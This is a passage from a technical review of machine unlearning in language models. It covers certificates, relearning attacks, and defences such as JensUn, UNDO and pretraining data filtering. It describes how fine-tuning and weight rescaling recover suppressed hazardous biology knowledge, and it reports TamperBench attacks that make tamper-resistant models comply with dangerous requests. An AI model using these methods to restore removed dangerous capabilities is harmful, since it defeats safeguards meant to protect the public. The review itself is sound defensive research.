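| Certified unlearning | The unlearned model is statistically close to one that never used the forget set | The success of any attack, relative to that other model | Yes, but the noise would destroy the model |
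| Relearning convergence delay | Strongly convex loss, gradient descent | The total error during relearning, from above | The delay yes, its limit no |
| Information content | The model holds no information about the answers | Nothing beyond the first step | There is no limit to compute |

### A guarantee that survives fine-tuning

Training and unlearning both involve chance, so certified unlearning treats their results as random. Let U be the unlearned weights and R the weights from a reference procedure that never uses the forget set. In the definition that Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, take over from differential privacy, the method has an (ε, δ) guarantee if every set S of possible weights satisfies

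$$\Pr[U\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in S]+\delta$$

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. Retraining from scratch achieves ε = δ = 0.

A relearning attack is a procedure that takes weights as its input. Fix its training text, its optimiser, its number of steps and its test for success, and suppose at first that it makes no random choices. Some starting weights then lead to success and others don't. If S is the set that does, the attack succeeds on the unlearned model exactly when U lies in S. The definition therefore gives

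$$p_U\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}p_R+\delta$$

where p_U and p_R are the probabilities that the attack succeeds on the unlearned model and on the reference. If the attack does make random choices, such as the order of its examples, the inequality holds for each outcome of those choices, and so it holds for the average.

Suppose ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001 and the attack succeeds on the reference model 1% of the time. Its success rate on the unlearned model is then at most e^0.5 × 1% + 0.001%, or about 1.65%.

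The argument holds for any number of attack steps, because a longer attack only changes which weights belong to S, and the definition covers every S. It also holds whether the attacker trains an adapter or all the weights, and whether or not they rescale the model first. It doesn't use the slope of the margin. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule for any function of the model, and mentions relearning time as one quantity that a developer could compare this way.

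The attacker must choose the procedure without seeing the model, but the procedure's later steps can depend on earlier results, for instance by trying ten learning rates and keeping the best. The procedure can also include some or all of the forget set, but nothing else derived from the original training run. An attacker who downloaded the original model before the developer unlearned it doesn't need an attack, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

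When the reference is easy to attack, the exchanged inequality gives a better limit. Applied to the weights on which the attack fails, it yields

$$p_U\;\le\;1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-p_R-\delta)$$

The next table gives the smaller of the two limits, with δ = 0.00001.

| Success on the reference | Limit at ε = 0.5 | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.65% | 7.4% | 99.3% |
| 40% | 63.6% | 91.9% | 99.6% |
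| 90% | 93.9% | 98.6% | 99.9% |

An attacker who trains directly on the answers will also succeed on the reference model, so the limit on the attacker's success is then close to 100%. This guarantee therefore restricts recovering unlearned knowledge but not teaching the model the answers, whereas Theorem 5 has to restrict both. The table also shows that ε needs to be small, since at ε = 5 the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

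### What the comparison leaves open

The definition only requires that some reference procedure exists. Koloskova and colleagues mainly use a retrained model put through the same unlearning procedure with an empty forget set. So the 1% in the example has to hold for that model, which may be much worse than an ordinary retrained one. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, point out that the guarantee "certifies indistinguishability, but not high utility". For example, a method that replaced the weights with random numbers would have ε = δ = 0.

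The guarantee also concerns training examples, not subjects. Koloskova and colleagues distinguish their problem from removing a topic from a language model. If virology textbooks remain in the retain set, the reference model can answer many virology questions, and the unlearned model may answer them too.

The 1.65% is an average over the developer's random choices as well as the attacker's, but the developer releases only one model. Some of the models the procedure could have produced may be much easier to attack. At most 3.3% of them can give the attacker a success rate above 50%, because otherwise the average would exceed 1.65%. But the developer can't tell from the certificate whether the released model is one of those.

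Hsu and colleagues study a related problem in image classifiers. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, more than 7% of the forgotten pictures showed "residual knowledge" after a very small change to the picture, meaning the unlearned model was more likely than the retrained one to recognise them. They argue that two models can satisfy the (ε, δ) definition and still disagree on altered inputs. That is true, but two models retrained with different random seeds would also disagree on some inputs, even though ε is zero for them. Disagreement between one pair of models therefore does not show that anything survived unlearning.

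### How much noise a network needs

Most certified methods require a convex loss, which has no separate valleys for training to end up in. A neural network's loss isn't convex. According to Koloskova and colleagues, earlier methods for neural networks still required a smooth loss, and most also required quantities that nobody knows for a large model, such as how fast its gradient can change. They describe their own method as the first to work for any non-convex loss.

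Its principle is to hide the starting point. If enough random noise covers the weights, nobody can tell whether they began as the original model or as a retrained one. The crudest version shrinks the weight vector to a length of at most C₀ and adds noise to every weight once, with standard deviation

$$\frac{C_0\sqrt{8\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}\approx19.4\,C_0$$

for the ε and δ used above. A model with a billion weights of typical size 0.02 has a length of about 632, so the noise on each weight would be around 12,000. Choosing a smaller C₀ doesn't help, since it shrinks the weights and the noise in the same proportion. Koloskova and colleagues mention this version only as a baseline that tends to perform poorly.

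Their own method spreads the noise over T steps of fine-tuning on the retain set, so that training can repair the model as it goes. With learning rate γ and gradients clipped to length C₁, the simplest form of the theorem requires noise at each step with variance

$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2T}\,(C_0+C_1\gamma T)^2$$

The noise per step can fall as T grows, but it accumulates. After T steps, its standard deviation on every weight is σ√T, which is at least 20.4 C₀ however large T is. The clipped gradients can move the whole model by at most C₁γT. In a model with a billion weights, the accumulated noise is typically about 640,000 times that distance. These figures come from the simple formula, and Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter one in practice. They also have a version with weight decay, which keeps the noise from building up but shrinks the original weights as well.

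Noisy fine-tuning harms accuracy even in small networks. When Dolgova and Stich applied it to ViT-Tiny, a small image model, on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% (guessing gives 10%), and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning afterwards did not restore it. They prove that the noise at each step cannot go below a minimum, however many steps are taken. This minimum applies to this way of proving the guarantee, so a different analysis might allow less noise.

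They also give a reason to expect that a method can't both reliably produce a good model and be much faster than retraining if its guarantee of this type holds for every possible starting point. Suppose noisy fine-tuning turned the original model into a good unlearned model in T steps, far fewer than retraining takes. The guarantee would also apply to a model with random weights, so the same T steps from there would have to produce a statistically close result. If the first run failed to reach the desired accuracy 10% of the time, the second could fail at most about 16.5% of the time at ε = 0.5. But the second run is training from scratch, so its success would contradict the assumption that retraining takes far more than T steps.

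Dolgova and Stich protect only the comparison that matters, between the original model and a retrained one. They replace C₀ with half the distance between those two models and add noise to one block of weights at a time. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this avoids most of the collapse. However, the certificate is then conditional on an estimate of that distance, and measuring the distance directly requires retrained models.

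A rough calculation suggests that language models would still be out of reach. On TOFU, Chen and colleagues measured a distance of 3.3 between a 1-billion-weight Llama and its retain-only reference. Hiding a difference of that size by adding noise once, at ε = 0.5, takes a standard deviation of about 32 per weight, or 1,600 times a typical weight of 0.02. Keeping the noise to a tenth of a typical weight would require an ε above a million. Spreading the noise over blocks and steps works better than adding it all at once, but it would have to work far better still to be practical for language models.

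### Certificates tested on small networks

*SoK* lists other routes to certificates for non-convex models, including approximate second-order updates and sparse updates to the most important weights, and expresses hope that they can be used at scale. The published tests are still small. Dolgova and Stich tested on nothing larger than CIFAR-10. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested certified methods on a network with about 55% accuracy on CIFAR-100. They also tested a small text model trained on Shakespeare, but only with methods that have no certificates.

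They use an audit to try to prove a claimed ε wrong. They divide the candidate forget data into batches, train on a random half of the batches, unlearn them, and guess from the resulting model which batches were used. If the unlearning is good, the guesses should be little better than chance. They repeat this many times and convert the number of correct guesses into a lower limit on ε, with 95% confidence.

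One method's proof assumes a convex loss. On the CIFAR-100 network, where that assumption fails, the method's lower limit was 142.5. The model also classified 67% of the forgotten pictures correctly, compared with 51% of new ones, so the failure was visible without a statistical test. Gradient ascent on the forget set followed by fine-tuning had a lower limit of about 80. The two methods whose proofs cover networks had lower limits close to zero. The audit assumes δ = 0, so it tests a slightly stronger claim than the certificates make.

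A limit near zero is weak evidence, though. Gradient ascent, which has no guarantee, scored only 0.17 on the Shakespeare model. One of the certified methods scored about zero even at ε = 100,000, where a certificate guarantees nothing. The audit can expose bad unlearning, but a model may pass only because the audit's guesses were poor.

A relearning attack can also serve as an audit. In the invented example at the start, the unlearned model answered 75% of the questions correctly after fine-tuning and the retain-only reference answered 36%, so they failed on 25% and 64%. If those were averages over many runs of unlearning and retraining, e^ε would have to be at least 0.64/0.25 = 2.56, ignoring δ, so ε would be at least 0.94. A developer who had claimed ε = 0.5 relative to that reference would be wrong. Relearning experiments on language models rarely repeat the unlearning often enough to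 support this calculation, but they still need the same comparison between the unlearned model and a retain-only reference.

### An upper limit on delay protects the attacker

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure how slowly forgotten data comes back. Let Φ(θ_t) be the error on the forget set after the attacker has trained on that set for time t, and Φ(θ*) the error when training has finished. The relearning convergence delay is

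$$\text{RCD}=\int_0^\infty\big[\Phi(\theta_t)-\Phi(\theta^*)\big]\,dt$$

This is the area between the falling error curve and its final level. In practice, Tran and Woo add up the differences over the first K training steps.

The area combines how much a model had forgotten with how quickly it relearns, and a developer may want to measure these separately. An excess error that starts at 4 and falls by 10% per step sums to 40, and so does one that starts at 2 and falls by 5% per step, although the second model had forgotten less and relearns more slowly. Some of the area also reflects ordinary learning, so an unlearned model's delay means little unless it is compared with the retain-only reference's delay.

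Tran and Woo's main theorem applies to gradient descent on a convex loss L. Let λ₁ and λ_d be the largest and smallest curvature of the loss at the unlearned weights θ_u. If each step has size 1/λ₁, with λ₁ taken at the current weights, then

$$0\;\le\;\text{RCD}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\,\big(L(\theta_u)-L(\theta^*)\big)$$

They assume that training always reaches the best weights, and that the ratio of curvatures falls along the way. A corollary replaces the ratio with β/μ, where the curvature is at most β and at least μ everywhere. This requires strong convexity, meaning μ is above zero. Another theorem states that the error from stopping the sum after K steps shrinks exponentially in K.

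Strong convexity describes a language model poorly. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum. But in the two-weight model with output abx, multiplying a and dividing b by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so every minimum lies on a curve of equally good ones. The loss is constant along that curve, so μ can't be above zero and the upper limit is infinite. Networks that allow the same rescaling have the same problem.

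Even where the assumption holds, the limit points the wrong way for a defender. Tran and Woo describe it as the cost at which a relearning attack is sure to succeed. A defender needs to know the cost below which an attack is sure to fail, and for that the theorem offers only zero. Take the strongly convex loss

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12(100x^2+y^2)$$

whose curvatures are 100 and 1, so that the step size is 0.01. The next table compares two unlearned models with the same loss.

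| | Start at x = 1, y = 0 | Start at x = 0, y = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 50 | 50 |
| Upper limit on the delay | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Loss after one step | 0 | 49 |
| Actual delay, summed over all steps | 50 | 2,513 |

The limit is the same for both models, but the first relearns everything in one step. The models differ in the direction in which unlearning moved their weights, as in the estimate of recovery time along strong and weak directions. The second model isn't safe either, because an attacker who used a step size of 1 for y would bring it to zero loss in one step.

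Tran and Woo design their unlearning method to raise the loss and the ratio of curvatures. That may slow real attacks, and measuring the delay is a reasonable way to test this. But the theorem doesn't prove that attacks will be slower, because raising an upper limit doesn't necessarily raise the quantity it limits.

### Removing information does not slow the attack

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* begins from the quantity a defender does need. It defines the hitting time of an attack as the first update at which the loss on the attacker's data, averaged over the attack's random choices, falls to a chosen level:

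$$\tau(\theta)=\min\{t:\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)]\le\kappa\}$$

A certificate is a lower bound, computed from the released model, on the hitting time of every attack in a stated family. Every attack needs at least one update, so a certificate is useful only if it is greater than one. With the measured constants, Theorem 5 does not give a certificate greater than one.

The paper then asks whether mutual information could supply such a number. If a model's outputs carried no information about the forbidden answers, would relearning have to take long? A model with a single weight a settles the matter. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct answer Y equals X, and the model outputs aX. The developer releases it with a = 0. Its output is then always zero, so it has no mutual information with Y, and no decoder could extract the answer from it. The attacker's squared loss is

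$$L(a)=\tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

because X² = 1. The gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one step of size 1 gives a = 1 and zero loss. A certificate that looks only at mutual information has to allow for this model, so at zero information it can't promise more than one update.

The attack takes only one step because the input already contains everything the task needs, and a single number, a, connects it to the output. The same model can arise without unlearning if a starts at zero and the training data never includes harmful data. The example therefore doesn't contradict certified unlearning. The reference model would also recover in one step, so p_R is 100% and the certificate gives no guarantee against the attack.

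Two models can also carry the same information but differ completely in how easily the task can be relearned. If the output is abX, the releases (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0) both always output zero. One gradient step of size 1 solves the task from (0, 1), but gradient descent never moves from (0, 0) because both gradients are zero there. This is no defence, since an attacker could randomly perturb the weights before training, but it shows that the choice between two perfect removals can affect relearning more than the removal itself does.

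Conversely, a slow relearning attack doesn't show that the information is gone. Suppose we train a one-weight model on one harmful example, whose label is +1 or −1, and then on many safe examples whose label is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight is 0.1 times the label after the harmful example and shrinks by a tenth with each safe one. After 50 safe examples, it is about 0.0005 times the label. Its sign still matches the label, so the weight has lost no information, and an attacker could read the label from the sign without any training. Yet fine-tuning on the harmful example at the same rate takes 22 steps to bring the loss down to 0.005, the same number as from a weight of zero.

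The paper also proves a result about hitting times, but it is another upper limit. Suppose the attacker uses gradient descent with learning rate η on a smooth loss, and the model's outputs respond strongly enough to changes in the weights, as summarised by a constant μ. Then each step multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − ημ. If ημ = 0.1, an excess loss of 2 falls to 0.1 within 29 steps. An attacker can use this bound to work out when to expect success. The paper acknowledges that a certificate of resistance would need the opposite argument, a limit on how much progress the attacker can make at every point along the way.

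### Rescaling changes the speed of an attack

The same paper explains why a change that doesn't affect the model's behaviour can speed up relearning. In a model with output abx, replacing a with ka and b with b/k leaves the output unchanged. But the gradient for the first weight becomes k times smaller and the weight itself k times larger, so each gradient step changes it k² times less in proportion. The rescaling has the same effect as dividing a's learning rate by k² and multiplying b's by k². Rescaling can therefore set separate learning rates for different parts of the model.

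Transformers allow this in their attention layers, which multiply "query" numbers by "key" numbers. Scaling the queries by α and the keys by 1/α leaves every product unchanged. The paper rescaled two models with 6.9 billion weights each in this way, one pretrained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology and the other on unfiltered data. It then fine-tuned them on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, with three random orderings of the data.

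| Model | Scaling α | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The table doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that filtering may add little or no resistance once scaling is taken into account. On held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, although that gap is uncertain with only 100 questions and three runs. A determined attacker would also look for the best scaling of each model, and the paper doesn't report the unfiltered model at α = 8. The experiment does establish that a difference in relearning speed can come from how the developer happened to write the weights.

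In a single run of an unlearning experiment, a small BERT model that had unlearned two news categories took 280 steps to recover them, but only 25 after rescaling by α = 32. A pretrained model that had never been taught the categories learned them in about 75 steps, while the unlearned model took 252 on average over three runs. Successful removal alone therefore can't explain the unlearned model's slowness, part of which was an effect of scaling that the attacker could undo.

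### What this means for bounds on the weights

Yin and colleagues define the constants in Theorem 5 for the weights as released. If rescaling the model doesn't count against the attacker's bound, the certificate has to hold for the rescaled version whose margin changes fastest as the weights move. In the earlier two-weight example, where the margin was ab − 3, the attacker can set a = 200 and b = 0.005. Moving b by 0.01 then brings the margin to zero. The attacker can make this step as short as it likes by choosing a larger a, so no distance in those weights can be certified.

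Certificates against weight perturbation have the same weakness. They prove that a property of the model holds for all weights within some radius of the released ones, which covers any fine-tuning run that stays inside that radius. They are therefore related to the simpler bound based on displacement. Better methods could enlarge the radius, but it would still depend on how the developer wrote the weights.

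A reachable-set bound follows training step by step and computes a range that must contain each weight at the end. Suppose every step can move each weight by at most 0.00001. After 20 steps, each weight is within 0.0002 of its released value. With a billion weights, the farthest corner of that set is about 6.3 from the released model, roughly 100 times the length of the certified path of the calibrated NPO model, if both lengths are measured over the same weights. To shrink the set, the developer would need to know which gradients the attacker's data can produce. A fine-tuning service does have the data, but it can then run the training and test the result instead.

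## Which defences make relearning expensive in practice?

Since no usable certificate exists for a language model, a developer has to judge a defence by the attacks it has withstood. Fine-tuning for a few hundred steps is usually enough to reverse changes made to a finished model. Two approaches have resisted fine-tuning for longer. One trains a fresh or damaged copy of the model on the unlearned model's outputs, which takes much of the compute of retraining. The other leaves the dangerous text out of pretraining, which takes little extra compute only if the developer hasn't trained the model yet.

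The natural baseline for relearning is the amount of training needed to teach the same material to the retain-only reference. A defence that makes relearning take that much training has done all that removal can do. If an attack takes more, the model is probably damaged or something is blocking it from learning, as may be the case after Margin Calibration.

### Training against the worst small change

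Sharpness-aware unlearning simulates an attacker at every training step. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, look for weights whose forget loss stays low even after the most damaging small change to them:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model has lost the knowledge, ℓ_r is the retain loss, and ρ is the length of the largest change considered. The inner step finds the change that raises the forget loss fastest. For small ρ it points along the gradient:

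$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert}$$

The outer step computes the forget gradient at the shifted weights but applies it to the original ones, with learning rate η:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big[\nabla\ell_f(\theta+\delta^*)+\lambda\nabla\ell_r(\theta)\big]$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the forget gradient is (3, 4) and ρ is 0.01. The gradient has length 5, so the inner step shifts the weights by (0.006, 0.008), which raises the forget loss by about 0.05. Averaged over training, the method roughly minimises ℓ_f + ρ‖∇ℓ_f‖, so it tends towards weights where the forget loss is flat. This is similar to reducing g₀, the starting slope in the curvature version of the bound, although g₀ is the slope of the margin, not the forget loss.

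Fan and colleagues train against weight changes within a radius of ρ = 0.01. A radius of 0.001 gave little protection, and 0.1 interfered with unlearning. Real attacks move the weights much further than 0.01. With Adam and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, one full-parameter step on a 7-billion-weight model can be about 0.8 long, or 80 times the training radius. Any protection has to come from flatness that happens to extend well beyond that radius.

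The next table shows their results on WMDP's biology questions, converted to accuracy. The model is Zephyr-7B, which scored about 64% before unlearning. Weight averaging, another of the smoothing methods they tried, averages the weights from several points in training.

| Method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
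| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO, weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

Sharpness-aware training clearly helps against the smallest attack. But training on 60 examples, each used once, still restored 29 of the 38 points that unlearning had removed. The method lowers MMLU by only two points, though NPO had already caused most of the drop (models unlearned with RMU scored about 57%). Sharpness-aware training also needs an extra gradient calculation for every forget step.

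Results from other groups are less favourable. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) report that forget accuracy in a sharpness-aware NPO model rose from 15% to 58% after relearning. They also say they couldn't get the method to work on their dataset, and the model's answers were already poor before the attack, so this is weak evidence about a well-tuned version. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that the method's resistance faded under longer attacks on small models. In Yin and colleagues' 2026 experiments on TOFU, a model called CRNPO, apparently NPO with a curvature penalty that Fan and colleagues also proposed, had about twice the ROUGE-L of plain NPO after an attack with a single example, though the two models may have started from different scores. All three groups were comparing the idea with their own method,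 so none had much reason to tune it carefully.

### JensUn and the held-out topics

Some unlearning methods damage a model because they make their largest updates at the start of training, before the retain loss has anything to correct. Singh and colleagues' method, JensUn, starts with small updates. It trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea" and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. Both loss terms use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two probability distributions with their average and has a fixed maximum.

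Let q be the probability the model gives to the next token of the refusal. The total size of the push on the logits is

$$2(1-q)\;\text{ for ordinary cross-entropy,}\qquad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}\;\text{ for JensUn}$$

At q = 0.001, these are about 2.0 and 0.007, and at q = 0.5, they are 1.0 and 0.27. The JensUn push grows as the refusal becomes more likely, and by then the retain loss is active and can oppose unwanted changes.

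The main test uses 100 questions about five lesser-known historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. A language model judges the answers, and a fact counts as forgotten only if the model being tested fails on every paraphrase of the question, with and without other worked examples in the prompt. Llama-3.2-3B knew 76% of the facts before unlearning and 0% after JensUn. MMLU fell from 59.6% to 57.7%, and a judge comparing answers to general instructions rated the unlearned model almost as highly as the original. A run took about 15 minutes on two A100 GPUs. Unlearning did more damage on a benchmark about famous people, where accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from about 60% to between 41% and 42%.

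Singh and colleagues then attacked their own models. They fine-tuned for 600 steps on unrelated facts or on the retain set:

| Method | Unlearning steps | Before attack | After unrelated facts | After retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU | 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn | 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Doubling the length of unlearning made JensUn much more resistant to the retain-set attack. Sondej and colleagues found the opposite with other methods, so their warning against long unlearning runs may not apply to every loss.

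In a harder test, the attacker had the forget questions for only two of the five subjects, and the questions on the other three were held out. The attacked model answered 3 of the 60 held-out questions after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the original model's 76% accuracy applied evenly across subjects, the original would have answered about 46, so the attack recovered roughly a fifth. A general tendency to answer "No idea" can't explain this resistance by itself, because training on the answers for two subjects should have removed that tendency for all five.

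The thousand-step attack is smaller than its step count suggests, because the two subjects supply only about 40 questions. At the batch size of 16 that Singh and colleagues used in their other attacks, the model would see each question around 400 times. By comparison, Deeb and Roger's attacker had 628 facts and tried six learning rates. Singh and colleagues don't give results for other methods under this attack, so it's unclear how many of the 60 answers it would have recovered from a model unlearned with RMU, for instance. The nearest thing to an outside check is Yin and colleagues' measurement on TOFU, where JensUn's answer margin stayed 3.5 above the reference's, about the same as for other methods.

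### Unlearning in layers

If a single mechanism suppresses the whole forget set, training on any part of the set may switch it off for the rest. Layered unlearning tries to build several mechanisms. Qian and colleagues split the forget set into parts and unlearn them cumulatively. With three parts, A, B and C, the stages are:

| Stage | Unlearn | Retain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C and the ordinary retain set |
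| 2 | A and B | C and the ordinary retain set |
| 3 | A, B and C | The ordinary retain set |

The model has to keep B and C during the first stage, so whatever suppresses A must be specific to A. An attacker who later trains on B may undo the suppression added in the second and third stages, but the suppression from the first stage should survive.

Qian and colleagues first tried this on a small classifier that sorts points on a plane. After ordinary unlearning of A and B together, training on B restored accuracy on A to 93%. After layered unlearning, it restored accuracy on A to only 30%. Layered unlearning didn't protect B in the same way, since training on A restored accuracy on B to 96%, compared with 93% after ordinary unlearning.

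The same one-way pattern appeared in Zephyr-7B with a layered version of RMU, where training on B brought back C but not A. With a layered version of SimNPO, the improvement was weaker but more even in both directions. Fine-tuning on raw documents recovered more from layered RMU than fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions did, by an average of 10 points when the attacker had later parts and wanted earlier ones.

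The defence therefore depends on which part the attacker holds. A developer could put the facts that attackers are least likely to have in A, but an attacker who obtains some of them can recover much of the rest. Unlearning also takes one run per part instead of a single run. Qian and colleagues, who ran all these tests, accepted models that had lost up to 10% of their accuracy on retained material.

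### The same outputs from different weights

A model that has suppressed something and a model that never learned it can give the same outputs. Lee and colleagues tested whether the two also learn it at the same speed when trained on it. They trained one model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. The English-only model is the retain-only reference for Korean.

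They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's predictions on both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But it learned Korean much faster than the reference when they fine-tuned both for up to 500 steps. They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same predictions, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. Both copies were trained on the same predictions and ended with the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The result was the same when the model had to unlearn multiplication and division but retain addition and subtraction.

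A developer can defend against relearning by unlearning in the usual way and then training a randomly initialised model to copy the result. The copy learns the unlearned model's behaviour but not the knowledge that remains hidden in it. In these experiments, the copy resisted relearning far better than the original, sometimes almost as well as the reference. However, its behaviour can't be better than the original's. On arithmetic, a model unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the retained skills and 6.8% on the forgotten ones, and copying it helped less than copying a model that scored 80% and 1.3%.

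Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also start from a damaged version of the unlearned one. They call this method UNDO. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise of the size normally used to initialise a network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. The developer then trains the damaged model on the unlearned model's predictions until it regains at least 95% of its performance on retained material. More damage means a longer repair and less left over for an attacker to revive. The noise itself matters less than the shrinking. Siddiqui and colleagues also damaged the weights and retrained on the retain set, but UNDO copies the predictions of a model that has already unlearned.

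To measure the trade, Lee and colleagues put each damaged and repaired model on a scale from 0, where it relearns as easily as the unlearned model, to 1, where it relearns no more than one trained on filtered data. If an attack brought these two to 80% and 20% on the forgotten skill (invented numbers), and the UNDO model to 35%, the score would be

$$\frac{35-80}{20-80}=0.75$$

For Korean, the score rose roughly in line with the compute used for repair. For arithmetic, only an α of at least 0.55 made much difference. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60 to 80% of the compute of retraining. That is a small saving, but UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires checking all of it.

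UNDO's results are weaker on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. With every weight shrunk by a quarter and no noise added, it slowed relearning of WMDP biology and cybersecurity under seven kinds of attack. But it also lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods reached a similar balance of robustness and utility. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run could unlearn first and get some of this protection at little extra cost.

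### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that could help with weapons from the data before training the model. They compiled a list of technical terms from the documents in WMDP's biology forget set and checked every training document for them. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two listed terms, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents. The other filter removed these documents only if a small classifier identified them as really being about the dangerous subject, and it used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

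O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data, and saw no loss in general ability from filtering. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the documents that had supplied the filter's list of terms, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran this attack twice with LoRA and twice with full-parameter training. The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one on dangerous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues estimated that they were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid a leading post-training defence.

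Choosing the longest answer to every WMDP biology question gives 46% accuracy, so a model can score far above the 25% chance level without knowing any biology. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868, and also tested 1,076 questions without showing the choices together. In studies that use the full question set, including most of those discussed earlier, some of the measured knowledge may be this kind of guessing. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to pick long answers would raise its score without restoring any knowledge of biology.

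The failed attack was also cheap in absolute terms. Each run took 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or about $100 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, and the attacker's text was about 1/1,800 the size of the pretraining data. The experiment shows that filtering can withstand a far longer attack than the other defences have faced, but a well-funded attacker could afford hundreds of times as much training. A later outside test, described above, compared a filtered and an unfiltered model of the same size. After a differently prepared attack, the filtered model was only six points behind on held-out questions.

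Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous text in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about it. Adding circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on dangerous text, prevented the models from using the passage. But no combination of defences held when the attacker could both fine-tune the model and supply passages. They also added false biology to the training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to replace than ignorance, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

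### Does filtering count as unlearning?

Filtering isn't strictly unlearning, because it removes material before the model can learn it. O'Brien and colleagues say that their work doesn't focus on unlearning. The difference matters most for removal requests. People usually ask a company to delete their personal details after training, when filtering can help only if the company retrains the model. Retraining would then be exact unlearning, provided the filter caught everything. With dangerous biology, the developer knows the subject in advance and can filter before training.

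A filtered model only approximates the retain-only reference, because filtering with a list of terms misses some dangerous documents and removes many harmless ones. Attacking it also differs from relearning in the strict sense, because the attacker is teaching the model for the first time and has to supply the knowledge.

When a model's knowledge is suppressed, the attacker only has to remove whatever is suppressing it, which is how five texts could restore hundreds of correct answers in *Beyond Forgetting*. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues trained on 305 million tokens about the right subject without closing the gap, although the two studies used different models and scoring methods. The Korean experiment is cleaner evidence because the two copies had the same outputs and were attacked in the same way.

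A model can sometimes learn something quickly even if it has never learned it before. A model that knows ordinary virology may need very little training to work out a particular dangerous technique, and a one-weight model can learn its whole task in a single step. Lack of knowledge protects best when the model is missing many separate facts that it can't infer from what it still knows. It protects less when the model lacks only a short inference or a willingness to answer.

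### When outsiders run the attack

Developers who test their own defences choose the attack and decide when to stop. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, cite a review by Casper and colleagues which found that papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers tested the defences, the best managed several hundred. (Stephen Casper, the review's first author, is also an author of both *Deep Ignorance* and *TamperBench*.)

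Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with nine attacks. For each combination of model and attack, they ran 40 trials to find the settings that did the most harm without lowering the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth. They scored harm from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model complied with dangerous requests. Every model, including five versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

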